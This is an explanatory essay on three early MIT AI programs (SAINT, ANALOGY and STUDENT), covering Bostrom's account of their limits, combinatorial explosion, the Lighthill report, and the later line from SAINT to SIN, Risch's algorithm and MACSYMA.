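# SAINT, ANALOGY and STUDENT: three early AI programs and what they show about AI progress

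## What were these programs meant to prove, and why does Bostrom cite them?

SAINT, ANALOGY and STUDENT are early artificial intelligence programs that doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote between 1961 and 1964. James Slagle's SAINT solved integrals from first-year calculus. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY solved picture puzzles from intelligence tests, of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these figures?" Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT read school algebra problems in English and solved them. All three students used LISP, a programming language that the computer scientist John McCarthy had designed for handling symbols rather than numbers.

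Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited the programs in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the prospect of machines that far surpass human intelligence. He counts them among the successes of AI's first years, then asks why those successes led to so little for so long.

### Proof that a machine could do it

Around 1960, people often claimed that no machine could ever do some particular task. According to Bostrom, AI researchers built small systems to refute such claims one at a time. A single machine that does the task is enough to refute the claim, even if it does it badly, inefficiently, or on only a few problems. Researchers could therefore work in microworlds, which are small, well-defined domains in which a pared-down version of an ability can be demonstrated, such as freshman integrals or simple line drawings. An earlier example of such a system was the Logic Theorist,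 which proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One of its proofs was much more elegant than the original, which challenged the view that computers could only do arithmetic.

A demonstration of this kind doesn't show how far the program's method can be extended. A program can do everything its author promised and still fail both on a wider variety of problems, such as geometry in SAINT's case, and on harder problems of the same kind, such as integrals that a good student can't solve.

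McCarthy called the period the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era, not entirely as a compliment. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), he listed "look ma, no hands" among the diseases of AI research. Someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact, often with no coherent account of how the program works. The complaint fits the three MIT programs poorly, because each came with a thesis that explained its method at length. But the worry behind it applies to them too, because other researchers learn little from a first success unless they can see which part of the mechanism produced it and whether that part would work outside the microworld.

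### What Bostrom says

Bostrom covers the three programs in one sentence, without naming them. He mentions programs that solved calculus problems typical of first-year college courses, visual analogy problems of the type in some IQ tests, and simple verbal algebra problems. These descriptions match SAINT, ANALOGY and STUDENT, in that order. The same list includes several other systems, among them Shakey, a robot that planned its own movements, and ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist.

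Bostrom writes of the whole list that the methods behind the early demonstrations "often proved difficult to extend" to a wider variety of problems or to harder ones. One reason he gives is the combinatorial explosion, the exponential or faster growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. It defeats methods that rely on "something like exhaustive search", which try every possible sequence of steps, or nearly every one.

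Bostrom qualifies his claim with "often", which allows for exceptions, and "one reason", which leaves room for other causes. He also doesn't say that SAINT, ANALOGY or STUDENT searched exhaustively, so whether the combinatorial explosion stopped these three depends on how each worked.

Bostrom says that getting around the combinatorial explosion takes algorithms that exploit the structure of a domain and use prior knowledge, through heuristic search, planning and flexible abstract representations. He thinks these abilities were poorly developed in early systems. He also gives reasons for the systems' limits that are unrelated to the explosion. The programs handled uncertainty badly, and their symbols were ungrounded, meaning that nothing connected them to the things they stood for. The programs were also brittle, so one slightly wrong assumption by a programmer could turn the output into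 nonsense. Data were scarce, and computers had little memory and slow processors.

Bostrom uses this history to make an argument about forecasting. Since the 1940s, researchers had expected machines with human-level general intelligence in about twenty years, and they had been wrong each time. Bostrom concludes that the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw, but not that AI is impossible. The record leaves open how great those difficulties are. The early programs did things that skeptics had said machines would never do, but they failed to scale up, so people who took a working demonstration for most of the job were also wrong.

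### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a program has to get from a problem to a solution by a series of steps. It has several options at the start, each of these leads to several more, and so on, forming a search tree. If there are b options at each step (the branching factor), a search d steps deep has about b^d paths.

Bostrom's example is a proof in a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference. He allows five choices per line, so a five-line proof has 5^5 = 3,125 candidates, and a computer can check them all. It can still do so for six lines, which give 15,625 candidates, and seven, which give 78,125. A fifty-line proof is ten times as long as a five-line one, but it has 5^50, or about 8.9 × 10^34, candidates. A machine that checked a billion billion per second would need nearly three billion years.

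Faster hardware helps very little, because each added line of a proof multiplies the work by five. A computer a thousand times faster can find proofs only about four lines longer in the same time.

The count assumes that each line has the same five options, whatever came before. In a real deduction system a line can also follow from earlier lines, so the options grow as the proof goes on. If the rule combines two earlier lines, the fiftieth line could draw on as many as 49 × 48 = 2,352 ordered pairs, besides the five axioms. By this measure 5^50 is far too low. Other features of real proofs reduce the number. Most pairs of lines do not fit the rule, many sequences differ only in the order of their lines, and a theorem may have several proofs, any one of which would do. The figure therefore illustrates exponential growth rather than estimating the search for any actual theorem prover.

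The usual remedy is a heuristic, a plausible but fallible rule for choosing what to try next. Suppose a heuristic cuts the average number of options at each step from 5 to 1.5. The table compares the searches with and without it.

| Depth of search | Paths at b = 5 | Paths at b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | about 8 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | about 3,300 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10^34 | 6.4 × 10^8 |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10^69 | 4.1 × 10^17 |

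At depth 50, the previously infeasible search now has 6.4 × 10^8 paths, which a machine that checks a billion paths a second can get through in under a second. The number of paths still grows exponentially, though. With b at 1.5, it reaches 8.9 × 10^34 again at a depth of about 198, so this heuristic has roughly quadrupled the length of proof within reach. The heuristic may also discard the only option that leads to a solution.

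Bostrom's example increases the difficulty by making the proof longer, while the number of choices at each step stays at five. Greater breadth tends to increase the number of choices, because a program that covers more subjects needs more facts and rules, and it has more options at every step unless it can identify the relevant ones. Over ten steps, five options per step give about 9.8 million paths, while fifty give about 9.8 × 10^16, ten billion times as many.

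### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

In Britain the combinatorial explosion became part of a dispute about money. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had used a sizable grant to help set up an AI department at Edinburgh. By the early 1970s Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer, the model most AI researchers in the United States used. The council seems to have had some concerns about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked on AI, for a survey of AI. He spent two months reading and asking around, and finished the survey in July 1972.

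The council published it the following year with four replies. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagree about nearly everything. Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a middle category, "building robots", meant to connect the two. He found respectable if disappointing progress in the first two, but he judged the middle category, where he put most of what AI researchers considered their central work, a failure.

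Lighthill said that, as a mathematician, he was inclined to single out one general cause for the disappointments: "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He was thinking of a program with a large store of knowledge, where the number of ways to combine the items explodes as the store grows, so his point is mainly about breadth and differs a little from Bostrom's. He applied it even to the program he admired most, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which held a typed conversation in English about blocks on a simulated table. He thought any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider domain would run into the same problem. In theorem proving, he believed the explosion had already cancelled out the gains from faster computers.

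Lighthill's second point has perhaps aged better. He observed that programs worked only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. He called such methods heuristic and saw the need for them as a serious setback to the more ambitious versions of AI, since the intelligence came from the programmer.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics because of it. He did not mind that people supplied the heuristics, since working out how to express knowledge so that it guides a search was one of the field's aims. He granted that nobody knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, and that nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would limit the explosion when a program had a very large store of knowledge. McCarthy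 gave much the same answer the next year. He said that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, is a device for reducing the explosion. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

While some replies to Lighthill were hostile, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him and saw little prospect of finding general principles for applying heuristics. Needham explained heuristics with an everyday example, the advice to go to London first when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. This advice is not always right, but it is based on sound knowledge of the facts and saves a lot of searching.

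The researchers have the stronger case on the narrow historical charge, since Slagle had put the word "heuristic" in the title of his SAINT thesis in 1961, eleven years before Lighthill wrote. But Sutherland said only that it was too early to tell whether heuristics would be enough.

The explosion may not have decided the verdict anyway. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, draws on Lighthill's papers and traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council gave this apparently independent report a preliminary steer. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, objected to the procedure. Lighthill listed leading Americans such as McCarthy among the people who had influenced the survey, but according to Michie he had only read their work and had never asked for their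 views.

The period that followed, when funding fell and scepticism grew, is called an "AI winter". It is harder to establish how much of it Lighthill caused. According to the archive that hosts his report, British academics and their funders suffered a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major British programme came only in September 1982. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Alan Bundy (2019), who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, says the report led to drastic cuts across the world as well as in Britain. Neither account gives a figure for the losses.

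The worldwide part of Bundy's claim needs some caution. Michie reckoned that American work was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Much of the American money came from the US military, over which a British research council had no say. Bostrom doesn't mention Lighthill when he explains the first winter. He attributes it to people realising by the mid-1970s that many AI projects could never deliver what they had promised. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

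SAINT, ANALOGY and STUDENT were by then about ten years old, and Lighthill's survey discusses none of them. In the replies to the survey, Sutherland placed Evans, who wrote ANALOGY, among the people who had done the most outstanding work in AI, and Michie cited Bobrow, who wrote STUDENT, for striking advances in getting computers to understand language.

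## How did SAINT solve integrals, and what became of its method?

Solving first-year calculus integrals seems to invite the kind of search that leads to a combinatorial explosion. A student learns a table of basic integrals and some tricks, such as substituting a new variable, and must pick a trick that turns the problem into something in the table. A bad choice can produce a harder integral. *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) described SAINT, a program that made these choices about as well as a good freshman. Slagle, who was blind and a chess champion, wrote it as his thesis under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

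### Safe steps first

SAINT first compared the integral with a table of 26 standard forms, such as ∫ cos x dx = sin x, and took the answer from the table if one matched. If none matched, it tried eight transformations that Slagle called "algorithm-like" because they are almost always the right thing to do. They include moving a constant or a minus sign outside the integral, multiplying out a power of a sum, and integrating the terms of a sum separately.

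Even these steps can go wrong. SAINT always split sums, and Joel Moses, a later student of Minsky's, gave ∫ (e^(x²) + 2x²e^(x²)) dx as an example where this fails. The answer is xe^(x²), but neither term has an antiderivative in ordinary functions, so a program that splits the sum can't integrate either one.

When no more algorithm-like steps applied, SAINT tried ten types of heuristic transformation, which carried a significant risk of being the wrong next step. Slagle relied largely on experience to decide which transformations were algorithm-like and which were heuristic. The most successful heuristic was to substitute a new variable for a part of the integrand whose derivative divides the rest. For example, in ∫ x sin(x²) dx, the derivative of x² is 2x, which cancels the factor x, so SAINT tried the substitution u = x².

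Each transformation replaced a goal with one or more subgoals, forming what AI researchers now call an AND-OR tree. If SAINT split the integral of a sum into two integrals, it had to solve both (an AND branch). If it found two substitutions for the same integral, solving either was enough (an OR branch). It tried the table and the safe steps on each new subgoal immediately, and put those it couldn't solve this way on a waiting list for heuristic methods.

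SAINT ordered the waiting list by depth, meaning how deeply each integrand was nested, and took the shallowest first. For example, the function 2xe^(x²) has depth 3 because it contains a square inside an exponential inside a product. Depth is a crude measure of difficulty, but a program can find it with very little computation.

After solving a subgoal, SAINT checked whether this also solved the goal above it, and pruned any branches it no longer needed. If the same integral turned up twice, it linked both occurrences to one subgoal to avoid repeating the work. It stopped unsuccessfully when it had nothing left to try or had used up its allotted work space.

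The computer that ran SAINT had 32,768 registers of memory, according to extracts from Slagle's 1963 journal article quoted in *SAINT*, an entry in HOPL, an online history of programming languages. LISP, supporting programs and SAINT each took up about a third, which left only about 3,000 registers for working on a problem. To save storage, Slagle left out partial fractions, a standard method that rewrites a ratio of polynomials as a sum of simpler ratios. When he gave SAINT two problems that required the method, it found nothing to try and reported failure.

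### An eleven-minute integral

One of Slagle's examples shows both the strength of the procedure and a wrong turn:

∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx

Neither the table nor the safe steps help here. The expression 1 − x² suggests the substitution y = arcsin x, which makes x equal to sin y and 1 − x² equal to cos² y. The integral becomes

∫ (sin⁴ y / cos⁴ y) dy

SAINT then generated three alternatives. It rewrote the integrand as tan⁴ y, rewrote it as 1/cot⁴ y, and used the substitution z = tan(y/2) to get 32 ∫ z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴) dz. The tangent and cotangent versions both have depth 2, since each is a power of a function of y, while the fraction in z is much deeper. SAINT took tan⁴ y first and substituted z = tan y, which gives

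∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz = ∫ (−1 + z² + 1/(1 + z²)) dz

The first two terms integrate to −z + z³/3, which leaves only ∫ dz/(1 + z²). Any calculus student would recognise this as arctan z, but SAINT could not look it up. And 1/(1 + z²) has depth 3, one more than 1/cot⁴ y, which was still on the waiting list. So with one easy step left, SAINT switched to the cotangent version. It substituted z = cot y and got −∫ dz/(z⁴(1 + z²)), which is deeper still, so it went back to ∫ dz/(1 + z²). The substitution w = arctan z turned this into ∫ dw, which is just w. Undoing the substitutions gives the answer:

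arcsin x − tan(arcsin x) + ⅓ tan³(arcsin x)

SAINT took eleven minutes in all. The successful path contains four heuristic transformations in a row, and the detour led SAINT to generate one unneeded subgoal beyond the alternatives it already had.

### How much did SAINT search?

Slagle tested SAINT on 86 problems. It solved all 32 that he had chosen and 52 of 54 from MIT's freshman calculus final examinations. An assistant selected the examination problems and excluded any that required partial fractions, so the second result is not a score on a complete examination. SAINT averaged about two minutes per MIT problem.

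The two failures were ∫ cos √x dx and ∫ x√(x + 1) dx. Substituting a new variable for the square root makes both easy. With y = √x, for example, the first becomes ∫ 2y cos y dy, which integration by parts solves. Slagle had suggested a method of this kind as an extension but had not programmed it. SAINT failed because it lacked such a method, and more searching with the methods it had would not have helped.

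Slagle also counted the subgoals that SAINT generated for the problems it solved. Davis's MIT lecture slides, *Problem Solving Strategies and Methods* (2019), reproduce the averages.

| Problems solved | Subgoals | Unused subgoals | Depth of solution tree | Heuristic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by Slagle | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 52 from MIT examinations | 4.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| All 84 | 5.3 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

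"Heuristic level" is the largest number of heuristic transformations on any one path of the solution, as Slagle explained in an email to Davis. The eleven-minute integral has a heuristic level of four. The MIT problems averaged less than one, and many needed no heuristic transformation.

SAINT's searches were tiny. In 37 of the 52 MIT problems it solved, it generated no unneeded subgoals. Davis adds that, on average, only about one rule applied to an expression, and that the deepest tree had seven levels. This means b in the b^d calculation was close to 1, so the number of paths barely grew with depth.

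Slagle compared SAINT, which took the shallowest subgoal first, with a variant called BSAINT, which took subgoals in the order it generated them. The order can matter only if the program has unneeded subgoals to waste time on, so any order would have done equally well on the 37 problems that had none.

The figures don't fit SAINT's reputation very well. MIT's *The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, another set of lecture slides, describes the program as working like an average engineer, with "lots of search and backtracking", yet it gives the same averages. The description may fit Slagle's design better than how the program ran on examination problems. But the averages leave out the failures, and examiners choose problems that students can finish in a few steps. Harder integrals might have produced much larger trees. Jean Sammet, a pioneer of computer algebra, wrote in 1967 that SAINT sometimes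 ran out of time or space because Slagle tried to handle such a wide class of functions.

### SIN: more knowledge, less search

The next major integration program was SIN (Symbolic Integrator), which Moses (1967) presented in *Symbolic Integration*. Like SAINT, it was written in LISP at MIT, but Moses designed it to avoid search where possible. Slagle had compared SAINT with freshmen, but Moses wanted a program that worked like an expert, who usually sees quickly which method a problem needs.

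The first of SIN's three stages used the heuristic that had been most useful in SAINT, which was to look for a part of the integrand whose derivative divides the rest. SIN tried this almost immediately, whereas SAINT had tried it only after its safe steps failed, and as one option among several. This method alone solved 45 of SAINT's 86 problems, in an average of 0.6 seconds each.

If the first stage failed, a routine called FORM looked for clues in the integrand and picked one of eleven specialised methods. For example, sin x pointed to the method for trigonometric functions. The chosen method then checked that it applied before doing any work. For ∫ e^x sin x dx, the trigonometric method would find that it did not apply, and FORM could look for another. The third stage held general methods that needed a lot of analysis or search. One of them, the Edge heuristic, used a mathematical theory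 of integration to guess the overall form of the answer, then worked out the coefficients. According to Moses, only two of the 86 problems reached this stage.

SIN solved all 86 problems, including the two that SAINT had failed to solve. It was often more than a hundred times as fast, but Moses warned that this figure was deceptive because SIN ran as compiled code, while SAINT had run through a slower interpreter. He estimated that under the best conditions for both, SIN would be only about three times as fast, because both programs spent most of their time on algebra such as simplifying expressions. The more important difference was that SIN usually chose a plan quickly and followed it straight to the answer.

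Some of SAINT's searching had made up for missing knowledge. SIN could call on a package for integrating ratios of polynomials, which three programmers at the MITRE Corporation had written for a system called MATHLAB. SAINT had nothing comparable. The effect is easy to see in Slagle's eleven-minute example. One of SIN's methods substitutes y = √(1 − x²)/x and gets, in a single step,

−∫ dy/(y⁴(1 + y²))

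This is the integral that SAINT reached on its detour and abandoned, with a different variable name. Partial fractions make it simple, because 1/(y⁴(1 + y²)) equals 1/y⁴ − 1/y² + 1/(1 + y²), and each term is a standard integral. The detour failed only because SAINT lacked this method, which Slagle had left out to save memory.

SIN also handled harder problems than SAINT. Moses rated it close to the larger printed tables of integrals. The physicist Harold McIntosh had used such a table to solve eleven fairly difficult integrals. SIN solved them too, "after some prodding", and exposed minor errors in McIntosh's answers. But the tables contained many general formulas for integrals with an unspecified exponent, and SIN could produce only a few of these.

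### What Risch's algorithm decides

When SAINT failed, its output did not show whether the integral had no solution in ordinary functions or the program had missed one. Given ∫ e^(x²) dx, SAINT worked for less than a minute and reported that it could not solve the problem. No combination of ordinary functions solves it. SIN could establish this for certain families of integrals, including this one. Robert Risch's *The problem of integration in finite terms* (1969) and its four-page sequel, *The solution of the problem of integration in finite terms* (1970), gave a far more general procedure.

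Risch's algorithm applies to elementary functions, which are built from x and constants using arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, and roots and other solutions of polynomial equations. Trigonometric functions are included because they can be written in terms of complex exponentials. Given an elementary function, the algorithm either finds an elementary antiderivative or proves that none exists.

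This is possible because of a nineteenth-century result by Joseph Liouville. If an elementary function f has an elementary antiderivative, then

∫ f dx = v₀ + c₁ ln v₁ + … + cₙ ln vₙ

where the c's are constants and the v's contain only the kinds of function already present in f, apart perhaps from some new constants. The answer can therefore contain new logarithms but no other new functions. Instead of trying one substitution after another, a program can work out what the v's and c's would have to be and check whether they exist.

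In *Algorithms for Indefinite and Definite Integration in Maple*, Geddes applies the algorithm to two similar functions, 1/(x ln x) and 1/ln x. For both, the algorithm's theorems leave only one possible form for an elementary integral, c ln(ln x), where c is a constant. Its derivative is c/(x ln x). This equals 1/(x ln x) when c is 1, so the first integral is ln(ln x). For it to equal 1/ln x, c would have to be x, which is not a constant, so the second function has no elementary integral.

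A finding that an integral has no closed form depends on which functions are allowed. The integral of e^(−x²) is not elementary, but if we also allow the error function erf, which is common in statistics, the answer is (√π/2) erf(x).

The algorithm also needs a way to tell whether an expression equals zero, so that it can avoid dividing by zero. In 1969 Daniel Richardson published a proof that no algorithm can do this for all expressions built from x, ln 2, π, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Partly for this reason, computer algebra programs still must rely on heuristics for some simplifications (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025, *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975*). Risch's method is a decision procedure only where the program can tell whether the expressions involved equal zero.

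Risch had also given the algorithm only in outline, and programmers needed years to implement it. Functions that involve roots are especially difficult. According to MathWorld's *Risch Algorithm*, no computer algebra system has a complete implementation for them. It cites work from May 2026 in which Desmond found elementary integrals that several systems had missed. One of them is

∫ ((2x + 1)e^x + 1)/(2√(x + e^(−x))) dx = e^x √(x + e^(−x))

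Anyone can check this by differentiating the right-hand side, but six systems, including Mathematica and Maxima, failed to find it with the strategies Desmond tried.

### From SAINT to computer algebra

In the late 1960s William Martin proposed combining his own MIT program for symbolic mathematics with SIN and MATHLAB. The result was MACSYMA, which the US military helped to fund. *Coded conduct* (Dick, 2020) describes how MACSYMA spread over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, to physicists, engineers and others across the United States. In the late 1970s a US Navy survey recorded hundreds of uses, including the analysis of circuits in the Sidewinder missile's control system.

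A version of MACSYMA survives as the free program Maxima. Its developers announced in *Documentation for SIN* that Moses had let them use parts of his 1967 thesis to document the code. Maxima's tutorial *Symbolic Integration* says that all major computer algebra systems still follow SIN's three-stage design. That may be too sweeping, but the line of descent from SAINT is clear. Corless and colleagues estimate that symbolic computation now has about a million dedicated users.

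MACSYMA's manuals still warned that some calculations grow exponentially, and that beginners often caused this by making a problem more general than they needed to. The size of the formulas grew rather than the number of paths, but this could also exhaust the computer's memory.

Researchers had thus extended machine integration from freshman exercises to a procedure that can prove an integral has no elementary answer. They did so by adding knowledge about integration that was of little use elsewhere. Moses found its limits in a closely related subject, differential equations. A companion program called SOLDIER used SIN to solve 67 of 76 textbook problems, but Moses could find nothing for differential equations that corresponded to the Edge heuristic.

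MACSYMA covered much more of mathematics than SAINT, mainly because its developers and users kept writing new procedures for it. Martin and a colleague, Richard Fateman, guessed that a mathematician knows about 10,000 facts, and they thought of most of these as procedures that a programmer could write down. SAINT had chosen its own next step, though only within freshman integration, whereas MACSYMA's users had to decide which procedure to use. Dick explains that they had to break a problem into parts the system could handle, and often found a workable sequence only by trial and error.

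## How did ANALOGY and STUDENT work, and where did they stop?

SAINT received its integrals as mathematical symbols and could start transforming them at once. ANALOGY worked on drawings and STUDENT on English sentences, so both first had to translate their input into something they could calculate with. Much of the difficulty in both programs lay in this translation.

### ANALOGY: from drawings to descriptions

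In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, Evans (1964) described a program in two parts. Part I turns each drawing into a list of objects and the relations between them. Part II uses these lists to find a rule that changes figure A into figure B, then looks for the answer that best fits the same rule applied to figure C.

ANALOGY could not process images, so Evans described each drawing by hand as straight lines and arcs, with coordinates on a square of side 1. He thought a fairly simple program could produce these descriptions from a scanner's output, using existing line-tracing methods.

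In his main example, figure A has a dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle. In figure B the dot has gone, and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C has a dot above a large closed shape with a Z inside it. The five possible answers are:

| Answer | What it shows | Change from figure C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dot above the large shape, Z inside it | None of the objects has gone |
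| 2 | Z to the left of the large shape | The dot has gone and the Z has moved |
| 3 | Z inside the large shape | The dot has gone |
| 4 | Dot above the large shape | The Z has gone |
| 5 | Z alone | The dot and the large shape have gone |

Part I first splits each drawing into its connected pieces, which gives three objects for figure A. It then computes how the objects are related. To test whether the rectangle is inside the triangle, it draws a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the drawing and counts how many times the line crosses the triangle. An odd number of crossings means the rectangle is inside, and here the line crosses once. Other routines work out which objects are above or to the left of others.

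Finally, Part I compares objects in pairs and looks for a rotation, reflection or change of size that turns one into the other. For example, it finds that the rectangle in A is the same shape as the one in B, and that the Z in C reappears in four of the answers.

Splitting a drawing into connected pieces fails when shapes overlap. Evans later improved Part I so that it could separate a triangle from an overlapping rectangle if the two shapes appeared separately in another figure of the same problem. Otherwise, the program could not determine which parts a person would see. Evans suggested that it could choose the most symmetrical parts, but he had not programmed this.

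### Choosing the strongest rule

Part II starts by pairing the objects in A with those in B. The rectangle can pair only with the rectangle and the triangle only with the triangle, so the dot is left over. The program writes a rule that removes the dot and records that the rectangle is inside the triangle before the change and to the left of it afterward.

The main method in Part II requires the step from C to the answer to add, remove and match the same numbers of objects as the step from A to B. In this problem, the step from A to B removes one object and matches two. The step from C to answer 1 removes none and the step to answer 5 removes two, so the program rejects both answers. For each of the other three, it can pair the two objects kept from A with the two kept from C in two ways, which gives six candidate rules in total.

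The original rule fits none of these answers because it describes a rectangle and a triangle, and C contains neither. Part II therefore weakens the rule for each candidate by deleting whatever doesn't hold in the new case. Answer 2 needs the smallest change if the rectangle is matched with the Z and the triangle with the large shape. Part II then has to delete only the details about these two objects' shapes, which leaves a rule that removes the dot and moves the inner object to the left of the outer one.

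The rule for answer 3 would also have to drop the move, because the Z stays inside. In answer 4 the dot is still there, so the rule could no longer specify that the object removed is a dot. The program ranks the six rules with what Evans called a "rather crude" measure of strength, which favours the rule that keeps the most detail. It chooses answer 2, as did everyone Evans had consulted.

The rule ANALOGY finds can depend on the available answers. In another problem, A is a small triangle inside a large one, B is the large triangle alone, and C is a small square inside a circle. ANALOGY chose the large circle, using a rule that removes the inner object. When Evans replaced that answer choice with a large square, ANALOGY chose the square, using a rule that removes the outer object and enlarges the inner one.

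### How well did ANALOGY do?

Evans had not given ANALOGY a complete test for which students' scores were available. He estimated that it could solve between 15 and 20 of the 30 analogy questions on a test for college-preparatory students, whose median score ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth grade. He took most of his trial problems from the same series of tests, so he had probably fitted the program to their style to some extent. He thought ANALOGY could reach about 25 with improvements he had already planned, mostly to Part I.

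He also reported a problem on which ANALOGY chose answer 3 while people generally preferred answer 5. The program's rule was not the one that people found most natural. The scoring measure only approximated human judgement, and Evans offered no theory of why people prefer some rules to others.

The published examples also overstate how much of the work ANALOGY did itself. *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, by Tomai, Lovett and colleagues, reports that half of the examples in Evans's fuller 1968 account used hand-coded inputs because of Part I's limitations, so those examples are evidence about Part II only. Tomai and colleagues ran their own, much later program on Evans's twenty problems, starting from sketches. It gave the same answer as ANALOGY on eighteen and solved one that ANALOGY had failed. On the remaining problem, it chose a rotation where ANALOGY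 had chosen a reflection, and both answers seem defensible.

Memory also limited ANALOGY, which was apparently the largest LISP program anyone had written. Its two parts did not fit in the computer's memory together, so Part I ran first and punched its results onto cards, typically 15 to 20 for a problem, which Part II then read. If Part II found no good rule, it could not send a figure back to Part I to be divided differently. Evans called this one-way flow a serious design constraint, although it also kept the program simpler.

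The number of possible pairings could have become a problem with more complicated drawings. Without restrictions, a program can pair three objects in one figure with three in another in 3! = 6 ways, and ten with ten in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. ANALOGY considered only pairings of similar shapes, which left very few in the worked example. But this restriction would not rule out any pairings between two figures that each contain ten identical dots.

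Allowing for added or removed objects increases the number further. In *Evan's Geometric Analogy Program*, Bundy (1979) reconstructed the method in the programming language Prolog. His version builds up a set of pairs one at a time and can leave any object unpaired. For two sets of ten identical dots, this allows about 235 million different sets of pairs. The test problems contained only a few objects each, though, and Evans wanted better ways of dividing figures and more properties and relations rather than a faster search.

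Part II did not use the geometric meaning of "inside" or "above", so in principle it could compare descriptions of other things. Evans thought this might be the most valuable part of his work, as a model for how a general problem-solving program could learn rules from examples. But he had tested it only on drawings, and a new subject would need its own version of Part I.

### STUDENT: from sentences to equations

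STUDENT began with a hand analysis of eighty algebra word problems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT progress report by Minsky, Shannon and colleagues. Bobrow chose algebra because equations are a convenient way to store the information in a problem, programmers already knew how to solve them, and textbooks supplied plenty of examples. He also thought a manageable part of English would cover many types of problem.

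In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) says a computer understands part of English if it accepts sentences from that part and answers questions based on the information in them. A program can meet this modest definition without knowing what any of the nouns refer to.

In a well-known example from O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a chapter of a programming textbook, Tom runs 45 advertisements, and his number of customers is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements. The problem is to find how many customers he gets. The original states it in one sentence of the form "if …, and …, then what is …?"

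Bobrow's STUDENT first replaces some words with standard expressions, such as "twice" with "2 times". It also tags words that show how a sentence is built, marking "is" as a verb, "of" as an operator and "what" as a question word.

Next, STUDENT splits the text into simple sentences by matching it against a list of patterns. Each pattern is a few fixed words with gaps that any words can fill. *student.lisp*, a later reimplementation of STUDENT (Norvig, 1991), includes the patterns "if …, then …" and "…, and …". These two are enough to divide Tom's problem into two statements and a question.

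The program then turns each simple sentence into an equation. "Is" becomes an equals sign, words such as "times" become arithmetic operations, and the phrases in between become variables:

number of customers Tom gets = 2 × (0.20 × number of advertisements he runs)²

number of advertisements = 45

answer = number of customers Tom gets

STUDENT treats each long phrase as a single variable, like x or y in algebra. It has no information about customers or advertising, and would do the same calculation if the word "customers" were replaced with "dragons".

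The original sentence has "number of advertisements he runs" in one place and "number of advertisements" in another, so at first they are different variables. STUDENT has a rule that treats two phrases as equal if the earlier one contains the later one as an unbroken string of words. With this rule the equations have a solution: 20% of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162.

### What STUDENT did when the equations were not enough

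Many word problems leave out facts that the reader is supposed to know. Eugene Charniak, an MIT student who later built a similar program for calculus, analysed how STUDENT dealt with these gaps. *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems* (Charniak, 1968) gives an example in which a car travels 15 miles on a gallon of gas and Boston and New York are 250 miles apart. The problem asks how many gallons the car uses on a trip between them.

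STUDENT can't get an equation connecting the three quantities from the text alone, so it searches its store of general facts. It finds that distance equals speed times time, and also equals gas consumption times the number of gallons used. It then matches the variables in these equations with longer phrases in the problem. For example, it assumes that "distance" means "distance between Boston and New York". Finally, it divides 250 by 15 and reports an answer of 16.66 gallons.

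If stored facts don't help, STUDENT tries other readings of certain phrases, which Bobrow called idioms. In one of his problems, the sum of two numbers is 111, one of the numbers is consecutive to the other, and the task is to find "the two numbers". STUDENT replaces that phrase with "one of the numbers and the other number". This gives it two unknowns that it can name, and it finds 56 and 55.

As a last resort, STUDENT asks the user for more information. Suppose a problem mentions "the number of students who passed the admissions test" and later "the number of successful candidates". Most readers would see that both phrases mean the same number, but neither phrase contains the other, so STUDENT can't connect them. It can finish the problem once the user says the two numbers are equal.

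The phrase-matching rule could also connect unrelated quantities. Charniak pointed out that if the question about the car asked about a trip between Paris and Peking, STUDENT would still answer 16.66 gallons. The stored equation contains only the general terms "distance" and "number of gallons of gas used". STUDENT would match the first with the distance from Boston to New York and the second with the gas for the trip between Paris and Peking, without comparing the cities. It printed its assumptions, so an attentive user could catch the mistake.

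### Where STUDENT stopped

STUDENT worked well within its limits. Many people would need pencil and paper for one problem it solved, about the ages of Bill, his father and his father's uncle. Bobrow wrote that, on an IBM 7094 computer, it answered most of the questions it could handle at least as fast as people did.

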